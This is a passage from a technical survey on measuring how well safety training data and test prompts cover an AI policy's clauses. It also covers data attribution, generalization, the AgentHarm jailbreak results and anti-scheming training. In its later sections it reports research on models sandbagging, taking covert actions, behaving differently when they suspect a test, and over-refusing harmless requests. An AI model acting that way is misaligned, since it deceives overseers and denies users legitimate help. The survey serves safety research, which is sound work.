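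Pairwise coverage reduces the number of examples needed. It requires every two values from different sets of columns to appear together in at least one example, such as Portuguese with the payment tool, or banking with a permitted case. Each clause has 119 such pairs, and each example includes six of them. A clause needs at least 30 examples, because there are 30 pairings of a language with a tool and each example has only one. A careful arrangement covers all 119 pairs with 30 examples, which makes 2,700 for the whole policy.

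Mazza and Levi's generator has a weaker requirement. For each example, it randomly picks one dimension of the task, one value for that dimension, and a label. This spreads the examples across individual values, but no step ensures that two particular values appear together in the same example.

Pairwise coverage still misses problems that depend on three factors at once. The 30 examples can include at most 120 of the 342 possible three-way combinations, or 35%. An agent that behaves badly only when it handles a banking request in Portuguese with the payment tool could easily go undetected.

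Software testers accept that risk because they expect most faults to depend on only one or two factors. It is unclear whether the same is true of trained models. Tests and training examples also differ in purpose. One test can show that a program fails in a given situation, but one training example may be too few to change what a model does there.

### Coverage by clause and by meaning

Lu and colleagues' system, POLARIS, has the most explicit published figures for clause coverage, though they are for test prompts, not training data. They count a clause as covered if the system has generated at least one query that would violate it, which is the formula with *k* = 1. By that measure, POLARIS reached 100% coverage for all 13 reported policy sources.

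The system's high coverage is unsurprising, because it writes queries for each clause. Existing prompt sets also do well. AdvBench, an older collection of harmful requests, covers 95% of Anthropic's clauses and 98% of DeepSeek's. MaliciousInstruct does much worse, covering 46% of OpenAI's clauses and 55% of Anthropic's. With *k* = 1, the measure can identify a poor set but barely distinguishes between good ones.

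Lu and colleagues also checked whether the queries matched the policy, and 92.9% did. The figure was 88.9% when they gave a model the plain text of the policies without first translating the rules into logic. At 92.9%, about 2,000 of the 28,660 queries in one batch would not match the policy. This would matter little if the mismatches were spread evenly, since the batch averages nearly a hundred queries per clause. If they were concentrated in a few clauses, the 100% coverage figure would include some clauses that the queries don't actually cover.

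The other measure compares texts by meaning and doesn't use clauses. An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, and prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine distance between two lists, treated as vectors, is 0 when they point in the same direction and grows as the angle between them widens. A prompt from an existing benchmark counts as covered if at least one POLARIS query lies within a chosen distance of it. Prompts that resemble few others in their benchmark get more weight, so that a cluster of near-copies can't dominate the score.

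| Distance allowed | AdvBench | HarmBench | SOS-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 96.1% | 45.2% | 8.9% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 73.9% | 54.2% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

The same queries that cover every clause cover 9% or 95% of SOS-Bench, depending on the threshold. SOS-Bench is about the misuse of scientific knowledge in fields such as chemistry and medicine, which the policies don't emphasize. When Lu and colleagues steered the generator toward those fields, coverage at a threshold of 0.5 rose to 68.9%. When they instead used another model to write queries from the same policies, coverage fell to 24.9%.

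Measuring coverage by similarity of meaning can show that the examples for a clause are all alike, which counting examples per clause would not. But it doesn't show which side of a rule an example is on. Customers asking for $199 and $201 back could send almost identical messages, but the shop's agent has to treat them differently if a rule sets a limit at $200. The distance between the messages would be close to zero, so a developer who had only the first would seem to have covered the second. Messages that are far apart may also fall under the same clause, such as a request for a customer's address and a request to confirm which street she lives on.

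### Policy maps

An earlier tool combined the two approaches. *Policy Maps* (Lam, Bigham and colleagues, 2025) presented Policy Projector, software developed at Apple for people who write rules for AI models. It places cases, each a user's input with the model's output, on a two-dimensional map so that similar outputs are close together. Users then define concepts, such as "medical advice" or "endorsement", and a language model finds the cases that match each one. Finally, users write if-then rules over the concepts. For example, if an output contains medical advice and an endorsement, the model should drop the endorsement and add a source.

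Gaps show up as groups of cases that no rule applies to. In one example, a fictional policy designer notices a group of cases about disputed territories. The nearest existing concepts are weapons and terrorism, so the designer creates a new concept and a rule that the model should stay neutral.

Lam and colleagues reject full coverage as a goal. They compare it to a map that shows every centimeter of the world, which would be immediately out of date and too detailed to navigate by. They would rather have designers choose openly what to include and what to leave out.

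Twelve people at Apple who worked on AI safety policy tested the tool. Each spent an hour with 400 emails and text messages and a model's summaries of them. They wrote new rules for problems such as summaries that guessed a person's gender wrongly or left out a physical threat the reader needed to know about. The software matched cases to concepts with 85.8% accuracy, so it would wrongly include or exclude about one case in seven.

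The map itself can be misleading. Lam and colleagues found that the basic version tends to put most cases in one central mass. Adding the concept labels to the calculation can separate the groups, but this may hide other patterns in the text. Users can redraw the map to see which gaps persist. The map also tends to group refusals together because it compares outputs. In a set of safety training examples, "I can't help with that" might come from clauses on weapons, privacy and fraud, and those refusals would land in the same place. A developer looking for gaps between clauses would do better to map the requests.

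### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Software engineers have argued for decades about whether test suites that cover more of a program find more of its bugs. A suite can't find a bug in code it never runs, but it can run the code and still miss the bug.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, built 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs by drawing at random from the tests that the programs' developers had written. They measured each suite's effectiveness with mutation testing, in which a tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change such as a reversed condition. A suite detects a change if at least one of its tests fails on that copy.

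Suites with higher coverage generally detected more changes, but they also contained more tests. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of the same size, the correlation was low to moderate. For Joda Time, a library for handling dates, it fell from at least 0.80 to almost zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, one measure fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, so coverage was still informative there.

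The result was stranger for the database program HSQLDB, where suites that covered more code detected a smaller share of the changes in the code they ran (a correlation of −0.35). Its high-coverage suites ran a lot of code without checking much of it. A matrix filled with examples in which the clause never comes up would have a similar defect.

Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that low coverage can reveal an inadequate test suite, but that high coverage doesn't show that a suite is effective. They also found that the stricter kinds of coverage added almost no information. DO-178B, the previous version of the aviation standard, required the strictest kind for the most critical software, and they suggested that this rule might raise costs without necessarily raising quality.

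Others disagreed about the role of test suite size. A study of 250 Java projects by Gopinath and colleagues, from the same year, found a strong correlation between coverage and effectiveness, and adding the number of tests did not improve its predictions. In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set* (Chen et al., 2020), Holmes, Gopinath and six other researchers set out to resolve the contradiction. They argue that researchers shouldn't hold size fixed. Developers often write one test per function, so the number of tests and the coverage grow together. Small suites with high coverage and large suites with low coverage are rare in practice, so comparing suites of equal size doesn't reflect the choices developers face.

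This makes sense for tests but applies less well to training examples. A developer with a generator can produce thousands of examples for one clause in an afternoon, so it is easy to make a large set that covers few clauses.

In the most recent reply, *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 language models write about 101,000 tests for 318 Java methods that had once contained real bugs. When they gave the models the corrected code, models whose tests covered more branches also caught more of the bugs, with a correlation of 0.86. The correlation barely changed when they limited every suite to ten tests, but it was usually below 0.2 among suites from a single model.

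When the models worked from code that still contained the bug, the correlation was weak in every comparison. In one case, the faulty method treated the same three letters as different if the program stored them differently. The model wrote a test that required this behavior, as if it were intended, so the test covered the faulty code but would fail if someone fixed the bug.

A developer who generates training examples from a misread clause, such as the airline's baggage rule, would make the same mistake. Coverage can be informative when the text behind the examples is correct, but it can't show whether that text is correct.

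*On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) summarizes several other studies, whose results are also mixed. In one, by Chekam and colleagues, fault detection increased significantly only once coverage was already high.

The table uses Lu and colleagues' figures to roughly compare three sets of AI safety test prompts by how much of Anthropic's policy they cover and how many violations they drew from two models, as judged by GPT-5-mini.

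| Prompt set | Clauses covered | Violations by Llama-2 | Violations by Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 95% | 0 | 218 |
| SOS-Bench | 59% | 1,034 | 1,871 |
| POLARIS | 100% | 832 | 13,722 |

SOS-Bench covers far fewer clauses than AdvBench but elicited far more violations from both models. The sets differ in size and difficulty, and the violation figures are counts, not rates, so three rows can't establish how coverage relates to violations. The rows do show that a prompt set can cover nearly every clause and elicit no violations.

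Nobody seems to have run the equivalent study on training data. It would need several training sets of equal size but different clause coverage, a model trained on each, and a separate test of how often each model broke the policy.

### When coverage becomes a target

Inozemtseva and Holmes warn that a fixed coverage target is unlikely to produce an effective test suite. With training data, a team could meet a target without improving the data. If a manager asked the owners of the invented policy for 100% coverage at *k* = 1, they could declare the nine empty clauses untrainable. Coverage would then rise from 90% (81 of 90) to 100% (81 of 81) without anyone writing a new example.

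A target of *k* = 20 encourages padding, since a model could bring all 27 clauses with 1 to 19 examples up to 20 by rewording the examples they already have. A quota can also produce bad matches. The OmniCompliance search agent was told to find eight to ten cases per rule, and it returned cases that predated the law.

Padding is worse in training data than in a test suite. A redundant test wastes some computing time, but every training example influences the model. Nineteen rewordings of one refusal push the model toward refusing and may teach it to turn down harmless requests that sound similar.

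A developer can make such tricks harder by removing near-duplicates before counting, and by logging every clause removed from the denominator and who approved the removal. An outside reviewer could also read a random sample of examples from the rows that filled up just before a deadline.

Weighting the clauses would also help. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* describes Productive Coverage, a measure Google introduced because ordinary coverage treats every test goal as equally important. Unweighted clause coverage has the same fault. Suppose five of the 90 trainable clauses are hard rules, on matters such as weapons and child abuse, and the company gives each ten times the weight of an ordinary clause. If three of the nine empty clauses are hard rules, weighted coverage is 99 out of 135, or 73%, compared with 90% without weights. The weights are a judgment about which harms matter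 most, so the company would have to publish them with the result.

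## Whether tagged examples cause the behavior they are filed under

The tags behind a coverage matrix record why somebody wrote each example, while data attribution estimates how the model would behave differently if the developer had left that example out.

Examples tagged with a clause may not cause the behavior it requires. The shop's demonstrations for clause 4.1 may have changed nothing, because the pretrained model might already have kept customers' addresses private. The sixty orphan refusals about competitors' prices may instead have made the agent wary of any question about somebody else, including questions about addresses. The tags would be the same in either case, so they can't show which examples caused the behavior.

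In ordinary software, one trace link is usually enough to establish both the purpose and the effect of a piece of code. A programmer writes a function to switch on the cabin pressure light, and the light comes on because that function runs. A reviewer can check this by deleting the function and confirming that the light no longer comes on.

Each training example shifts the model's weights slightly, and thousands of other examples shift the same weights. The finished model contains only the combined result. To find out what one example did, someone has to retrain the model without it or estimate the result of doing so.

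### Estimating the effect of one example

The most direct measure is leave-one-out influence. Let *f* be a number that describes a behavior, such as the share of large refunds for which the agent seeks approval. For a training example *z*:

influence of *z* = *f*(model trained on all examples) − *f*(model trained on all examples except *z*)

If the agent seeks approval 95% of the time when trained with the example and 94% when trained without it, the example's influence is one percentage point. Measuring this for every example means retraining the model once per example. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) calls this prohibitively expensive even for small models. Chance differences between training runs would also hide most effects that small.

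Influence functions, a technique from statistics, avoid the retraining by estimating what would happen if the example counted slightly more. The formula is:

I(*z*) = −∇*f*(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights and L(*z*, θ) is its loss on the example, which measures how badly it predicts the example's answer. The gradient ∇L(*z*, θ) is the direction of weight change that raises the loss fastest. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, which is why there is a minus sign.

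H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the shift in directions where the other examples strongly constrain the weights and enlarges it where they don't. Multiplying by ∇*f*(θ) then converts the shift in weights into a change in behavior.

If I(*z*) is positive, giving example *z* more weight should strengthen the behavior. Removing one of *N* training examples lowers its weight by 1/*N*, so I(*z*)/*N* approximates the example's leave-one-out influence.

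The calculation needs a measure of behavior that varies smoothly with the weights, so a yes-or-no result won't work. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the average log-probability that the model assigns to a set of reference answers.

The Hessian of a model with 7 billion parameters has 49 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended influence functions to models of up to 52 billion parameters. Kowal and colleagues needed 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 training examples. A method that only compares the model's internal activity on each example with a direction that represents the behavior took 57 seconds.

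Reliability is a bigger problem for influence functions than compute. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) tested them on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) notes that they estimate something closer to how the finished model would shift if it trained a little further while staying near its current state, not the effect of retraining from scratch. They can also miss the influence of several examples that teach the same thing, when only removing all of them has a visible effect.

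Luo and colleagues tested the predictions by retraining four open models. They ranked each model's fine-tuning examples by estimated influence on whether the model declines to answer questions that have no reliable answer. Then they deleted the 2.5% of examples at either end of the ranking, or doubled their weight. Neither change reliably moved the behavior in the predicted direction, and in some cases it moved the opposite way.

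If the estimates were dependable, attribution could reveal effects that tags miss. In one highly ranked example, a user asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the assistant replies that it can't provide one for a fictional character. A tagger might well file this under privacy, but by the estimate it was among the examples that most encouraged the model to admit that it can't predict when AI will take over the world.

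### Tracing harmful answers to preference pairs

The strongest result on real safety data comes from *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026), which studied OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developer released the training data and intermediate versions. After training on 378,341 preference pairs, the model still refused harmful requests on their own, but it had begun to comply about 7% of the time when the user added a harmless instruction such as a word limit.

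Xiao and Aranguri fed each pair to the earlier version of the model and recorded the difference in its internal activity between the better and worse answers. They also recorded the difference between harmful answers and refusals on 150 prompts that triggered the fault. Pairs whose difference pointed in the same direction as this second difference ranked highest. To check the ranking, they changed the top pairs, retrained the model and measured how often it responded harmfully to 120 prompts. The model trained on the unchanged data had a harmful response rate of 7.63%.

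| How they chose the pairs | Removed 3,000 | Removed 12,000 | Removed 30,000 | Swapped the answers in 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | 4.96% |
| Gradients, related to influence functions | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% | 2.51% |
| Internal activity | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% | 1.66% |
| A language model rating how toxic each answer was | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | 3.73% |

This is good evidence of causation because the researchers retrained the model, but it covers only one fault in one model family. Results can also vary by chance, as in the random row, where removing random pairs left the rate anywhere from 6.67% to 8.18%.

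Many of the top-ranked pairs had a harmful request, an "accepted" answer that complied and a "rejected" answer that refused. The developer had sampled answers from 20 language models and had another model grade them, so nobody had chosen this on purpose. A clause tag with a separate relation for each answer would have recorded the accepted answer as a violation. Checking for such violations requires no attribution, and the last row of the table suggests that it could prevent much of the harmful behavior. The rating model rated only the toxicity of the answers, yet removing the 3,000 pairs it rated highest, under 1% of the data, more than halved the harmful rate.

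Attribution can also compare whole stages of training. Google DeepMind's interpretability team fine-tuned a Gemini model that had only been through pretraining, and reported that most safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and fine-tuning, with reinforcement learning adding little. The team warns against applying this to other model families. Where the finding holds, even thorough tags on the reinforcement learning graders would describe a stage that had little to do with the model's safety.

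### Retraining without one clause

A developer with clause tags can test this more directly by training one model on all the data and another on everything except the examples for one clause, then giving both the same tests for every clause. The shop could drop its 45 examples for clause 4.2 and see how often each model pays a large refund without approval, reveals an address or deletes an account without checking who is asking. The account deletion test works even though clause 4.3 has no training examples.

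There are four possible outcomes:

| Behavior on clause 4.2 | Behavior on the other clauses | What follows for the tags |
|---|---|---|
| Gets worse | Stays the same | The examples cause the behavior they are filed under, and little else |
| Gets worse | Gets worse | They cause it, but they also support other clauses that the tags don't name |
| Stays the same | Gets worse | They matter, but for a different clause from the one on the tag |
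| Stays the same | Stays the same | The test found no effect |

The combination in the third row has a plausible explanation. All the refund examples show an agent pausing for a human before it acts. Pretraining may have been enough to make the agent careful with money, while the refund examples may have taught it to pause before deleting an account. If so, staff who deleted the refund examples as unnecessary would make the agent less reliable at following the account-deletion clause, which never had any examples of its own.

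If nothing gets worse, the examples may still have worked. The model may already have followed the clause before any safety training, which the shop can check by testing that earlier version. Other examples may also teach the same behavior. In that case, a model trained on the 45 examples alone should improve. Or the examples may have failed. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian Portuguese model whose preference training reached near-perfect scores on the training pairs. When the model wrote its own answers to 16 harmful test requests, it refused none, though a coverage matrix would have counted all the training pairs.

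As a control, the shop should train a third model without 45 randomly chosen examples, because any removal can change the results. It should also train each version several times. Removing an example with more than one tag affects more than one behavior. Dropping the trajectory about the coat refund, for instance, also removes an example of keeping an address private, so the shop should repeat the test with shared examples left in.

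Testing by clause takes far less compute than testing by example. The invented company with 90 trainable clauses would need 90 retrainings plus the controls, though checking every pair of clauses for redundancy would take another 4,005. Using a smaller model could reduce the compute needed. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* retrained 270 models of 67 million parameters with different groups of data removed, to study how models learn grammar. It cites a finding that training data tend to affect small and large models in correlated ways. That may not hold for safety, since *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that the harmful examples that do the most damage differ from model to model.

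Developers already run controlled comparisons of this kind. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes two OpenAI models that have the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training, and differ only in their approach to safety. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for the clauses of a real policy. Baines and colleagues came close with a fictional shipping charter, but their models all trained on documents about all seven clauses.

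*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the reverse test, which keeps one category of harm and drops the rest. The researchers started with a 7-billion-parameter model trained only to be helpful and wrote four short constitutions based on different ethical views. For each constitution, they trained one model on 500 safety examples from many categories and another on 500 about harassment alone. Two other models had screened the harassment examples and flagged two with chemical or biological content, which the researchers removed. Each training set also included 500 ordinary helpful examples.

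On requests about chemical and biological harm, the starting model gave harmful answers 97.6% of the time, the broadly trained models 7.6% to 13.8%, and the harassment-only models 31.9% to 44.3%. Depending on the constitution, the harassment-only models achieved 60% to 78% of the broadly trained models' improvement without any chemical or biological examples. An auditor who saw only the broad model and its tags would probably have credited all of its improvement to those examples.

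The harassment-only models lacked examples from every other category, so their results probably overstate the effect of dropping one clause. A third group of models, trained only on examples about illegal acts, did roughly as well on chemical and biological requests as the broad ones (4.8% to 14.3%). But the researchers had screened those examples only for misinformation, so some may have involved drugs or weapons. Anyone running a clause-removal test should first check whether the examples contain content outside their labeled category.

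### Behavior from data that no clause would list

Removing the examples tagged with a clause tests only whether those examples contribute to the behavior. Some behavior comes from data that nobody would think to tag with that clause.

Betley and colleagues (2025) described the best-known case, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned language models on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

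The damage also varies across test questions, as Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* The model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could help predict how badly it would answer afterwards, so the damage depends partly on what the model learned earlier. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites work that traces some of the internal features involved to pretraining documents, which no company tags by clause.

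This undermines tracing a behavior back to the examples that caused it. Suppose the shop's agent starts giving customers dangerous medical advice. An investigator would pull the examples tagged with the clause on medical advice and find nothing wrong with them. The cause might be a batch of investment tips that a contractor added for another product. If the company has a clause on financial advice, a reviewer could still find the batch by checking whether its answers comply, because the tips are visibly risky, but that is not the clause the agent broke.

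Subliminal learning is harder to catch because the data look harmless. Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported the effect, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes their design. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats, for instance, and have it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A "student" model then trains on the numbers alone. When asked for its favorite animal, the student may answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

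According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), Cloud and colleagues had already discarded 23% to 38% of the number lists for breaking format rules. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) follows the same protocol with 10,000 lists per student and uses lists from an uninstructed model as a control.

Researchers disagree about what causes subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights. If that is right, developers who train all the weights may have less to worry about. Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to pass traits between different kinds of model, but *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* cites a later study that did so with ordinary text. The later result matters more here because safety training examples are mostly ordinary text and other models write many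 of them.

A reviewer could read all 10,000 lists without finding a clause that they break. Labeling the lists as orphans wouldn't help either, because most of a model's training data doesn't correspond to any safety clause. Even knowing what the teacher was told may not be enough. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can pick up a related trait instead of the teacher's own, so a test for the original trait might not detect anything.

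The practical remedy is to record in each tag which model wrote the example and what instructions it had, along with the clause. Xiao and Aranguri's data supports this, although the fault they studied came from visibly bad answers. When they removed every pair from the four source models that contributed most to the harmful behavior, its rate fell to 1.17%, lower than any result in the table above.

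### Using tags to repair data

Tags can be useful even if they don't identify which examples cause a behavior. A developer that wants to change a behavior needs to know where to put better answers, and finding this out can be easier than working out which old answers caused the problem.

Luo and colleagues have the best evidence for this. Deleting and reweighting examples had failed, but keeping the same examples and rewriting their answers moved the behavior in the intended direction. They then tried the method on refusals with a version of OLMo 2 7B. Higher scores are better in every column, and the last column measures whether the model answers harmless requests that sound harmful.

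| Change to the fine-tuning data | Harmful requests (WJB) | Harmful requests (HarmBench) | Harmless requests (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.516 |
| Delete the examples with the most positive estimated influence | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.472 |
| Rewrite those examples as refusals | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.252 |
| Rewrite random examples as refusals | 0.795 | 0.844 | 0.504 |
| Rewrite random examples to encourage compliance | 0.346 | 0.631 | 0.444 |

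Rewriting the selected examples made the model safer but halved its score on harmless requests. Luo and colleagues suspect that their target set was too broad because it combined many kinds of refusal. Clause tags would let a developer build a separate target set for each clause and include permitted near-misses, but nobody has tested whether that would prevent the drop in score.

Turning random examples into refusals did almost nothing, so it matters which examples a developer rewrites. Luo and colleagues chose theirs using influence estimates, and choosing by tag might not work as well. In their experiments on unanswerable questions, they also rewrote the examples most clearly about unanswerability. This barely strengthened the behavior, probably because many of those examples already had the right answer.

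An example filed under the right clause with a correct answer needs little repair. The examples worth repairing are those where a clause applied and the answer ignored it. Many of those will be in the general training data, which nobody tagged because nobody thought of it as safety data. A developer that wants to use tags for repairs should therefore run its clause classifier over all its fine-tuning data.

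## How far trained behavior extends beyond the covered clauses and situations

Suppose retraining confirms that the shop's 45 examples for clause 4.2 have the effect their tags describe, and its agent now asks a supervisor before paying large refunds. Customers will still make requests unlike any of the 45. Whether the agent also asks a supervisor in those cases depends on generalization, or how trained behavior carries over to situations absent from the training examples. A coverage matrix can't show whether it will, because it only counts existing examples.

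### Seven kinds of new situation

A model can generalize well in one way and badly in another, so it helps to distinguish the kinds of generalization. The table gives an invented example of each from the shop.

| Kind of generalization | What the examples contain | What the agent meets later |
|---|---|---|
| New wording, same clause | A customer asks for a $350 refund | A customer asks the shop to "make it right" about a $350 coat |
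| Uncovered clause | Approval before large refunds (4.2) | A stranger asks to delete an account (4.3) |
| Chat to tool use | The assistant declines to type out another customer's address | The agent sends a courier a file that contains every customer's address |
| One step to many | One refund of $350 | Two refunds of $175 for the same coat, an hour apart |
| New language | Requests in English | The same request in Portuguese |
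| Pressure from goals or users | A patient customer | A customer whose rent is due tonight, and a target of fifty closed tickets an hour |
| Permitted requests | Refusals to reveal someone else's address | A customer asks which address the shop has for her |

Extra columns for tools and languages would let the shop track two of these rows. Wording is harder to track, since nobody can list every way to ask for a refund. The pair of $175 refunds would get a column only if somebody had already thought of splitting a refund.

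In the last row, the trained behavior carries over too far, and the agent refuses something it should do. A test made up only of harmful requests can't detect this and may even reward it. Jiang and colleagues tested their guard model on six benchmarks that other teams built, and it scored 99.2 out of 100 on one of them, AgentHazard. Every trajectory in that benchmark is unsafe, so a guard that labeled everything unsafe would have scored 100.

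### Refusals in chat and refusals by agents

The standard evidence on whether trained behavior carries over from chat to tool use is *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), which is now two years old. It contains 110 explicitly malicious tasks for agents, covering 11 kinds of harm. In one task, the agent has to find someone on the dark web who makes fake passports and email them an order. The tools are simulated, so nothing reaches the real internet. A program checks whether the agent used the right tools in the right order, and a language model answers only narrow questions, such as whether the email asks for a passport.

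The researchers also wrote similar requests that a model could answer in a single chat message and compared how often four models refused each version. They repeated the comparison with a jailbreak, a fixed block of text around the request meant to stop the model from refusing.

| Model | Agent tasks | Chat requests | Agent tasks, with jailbreak | Chat requests, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
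| GPT-4o | 50.0% | 72.7% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 81.8% | 88.6% | 90.9% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.4% | 93.2% | 68.2% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 95.5% | 29.5% | 72.7% |

Without the jailbreak, every model refused more often in chat. Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that refusal training may have focused on chat and sometimes fails to transfer. The gap is only seven points for each Claude model, though. The researchers report using 76 tasks for the comparison, but all sixteen percentages are multiples of 1/44, so each probably rests on 44 requests. In that case, each Claude model's gap is a difference of three requests, and GPT-4o's is a difference of ten. Under the jailbreak, Claude 3 Haiku refused less often in chat.

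The jailbreak transferred very well from chatbots to agents. The researchers took a template that worked on chatbots, made minor changes to mention tool calls, and tuned it mostly on one task. On the main set of agent tasks, it cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate from 85.2% to 16.7%. Some providers also let developers force the model to call a tool, and turning on this ordinary setting cut Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rate from 83.7% to 63.3%. A developer who trained on refusals with the setting off would have no reason to expect this drop.

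A late refusal can also be more effective when a task has many steps. An agent that searches for a forger, reads two websites and then declines to send the email has still prevented the order, whereas a chatbot that stops partway through a harmful answer may already have given the dangerous part away. GPT-4o sometimes changed course midway without refusing outright, for instance by writing a tweet that discouraged self-harm when asked for one encouraging it. A training set of first-message refusals would contain no examples of late refusals or such changes of course.

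Each harmful task has a harmless counterpart, which for the fake passport is an email to a UK consular office to report a lost passport. The models almost never refused the harmless tasks, which suggests that they weren't also refusing ordinary work. But the researchers wrote these tasks so that models would be unlikely to refuse them. A harder permitted task would look much more like the harmful one. For example, a journalist might want the agent to find forgers' websites and contact nobody.

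AgentHarm's tasks are all in English and each has only one user message, so it can't measure how well models keep refusing in other languages or when a user keeps arguing.

### Evidence that training can carry over widely

In December 2024, OpenAI described a training method that seemed to generalize much better. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan et al.) teaches a model the text of the safety policy and has it reason from that text before it answers. A model first receives a request with the relevant policy and writes its reasoning and an answer. A judge model that can also see the policy discards poor attempts. The developers then remove the policy from the request and train on what remains, so the model must learn to recall the rules unprompted. Reinforcement learning follows, scored by a judge that can see the policy.

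The method made OpenAI's models harder to jailbreak while reducing refusals of harmless requests. A model trained this way with safety examples only in plain English did about as well on foreign-language and encoded requests as one that had trained on such requests. The model already knew the other languages from pretraining, so the safety examples only had to teach it how to handle a harmful request.

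In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, tried the method on scheming, a harder problem in which a model pursues a goal its developers don't want and hides it from them. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, by Schoen and colleagues, uses covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, as a broad proxy for scheming. In one scenario, the model reads that it won't be deployed if it does too well on chemistry questions, and it has the chance to get some wrong on purpose.

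"Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training" describes training OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason from a short specification. The specification's main principles are to take no covert actions, not to deceive strategically, and to bring conflicts to a human. Across 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments that differed from the training environments, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

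That is about a thirtyfold drop, in situations for which nobody had written training examples. A coverage matrix for this specification would have had a handful of rows and no cells for most of the test environments, and these gaps would have made the training look far weaker than it was.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, seriously complicates this result. After the training, the models' written reasoning mentioned more often that the situation was probably an evaluation. The researchers also found causal evidence that models act covertly less often when they take the situation for a test and more often when they take it for real use. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that some of the drop came from models getting better at spotting tests. Nobody knows how large that share is, so the drop in real use, which is what matters, could be smaller than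 the measured one.

Newer work on agents also reports wide transfer between tools. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) compares defenses developed on 55 file-system tasks, either by training the model or by building up a store of safety experience. The researchers then tested the agents, without adapting the defenses, in eight other settings, including GitLab, Reddit and a shop's administration pages. Attacks on unprotected agents succeeded between 41.0% and 63.4% of the time, depending on the model. One defense, MAGE, cut this to between 15.9% and 33.6%, and the paper's own method, ReDiR, cut it to between 0% and 6.8%. ReDiR's highest attack success rate in any single setting was 13.3%.

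It would be a mistake to leave most of the tool columns empty yet, although these figures suggest that little would be lost. If the attacks follow the same patterns in all nine settings, the results cover new tools but not new kinds of attack.

### Why safe behavior may carry over less well than skill

Other 2026 results point the opposite way. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) compared how well an agent learns to do a job with how well it learns to do the job safely. In its most realistic experiment, an agent creates records and handles data in customer-management software through a text version of a web browser. A small open model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, learned to imitate GPT-5.2.

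The teacher's instructions included safety requirements in one version but not in the other. For example, it had to tell the user before saving personal information and warn them if an email address was invalid. The researchers then measured how far the student's actions differed from the teacher's, on both the kinds of task it had trained on and new ones. They ran a similar experiment with a simulated drone.

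| Setting | What the teacher did | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer software | Ignored safety | 15.77 | 16.93 |
| Customer software | Followed safety requirements | 16.48 | 25.94 |
| Drone | Ignored safety | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Drone | Avoided no-go areas | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Drone | Prepared for the worst disturbance | 0.71 | 194.16 |

In the customer software, the student copied both teachers about equally well on familiar tasks. On new tasks with the same safety requirements, its error rose by 7% when it copied the teacher that ignored safety and by 57% when it copied the safe one. An agent trained on hundreds of correctly tagged examples of telling users before saving their data might still save data silently when it edits a contact, if all those examples came from tasks that create accounts.

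Slutzky and colleagues think that part of the reason is inherent in safety and would remain even with better training methods. Their argument uses the Lipschitz constant, which is the most a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. A function with a high constant is harder to learn from examples, because two nearly identical inputs can have very different outputs. The shop's $200 limit has this effect, so the agent needs examples of refunds both just above and just below that amount, whereas one example would teach it to handle both if there were no limit.

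They prove a version of this for a simple control problem, in which a system's state *x* changes at each step by the rule

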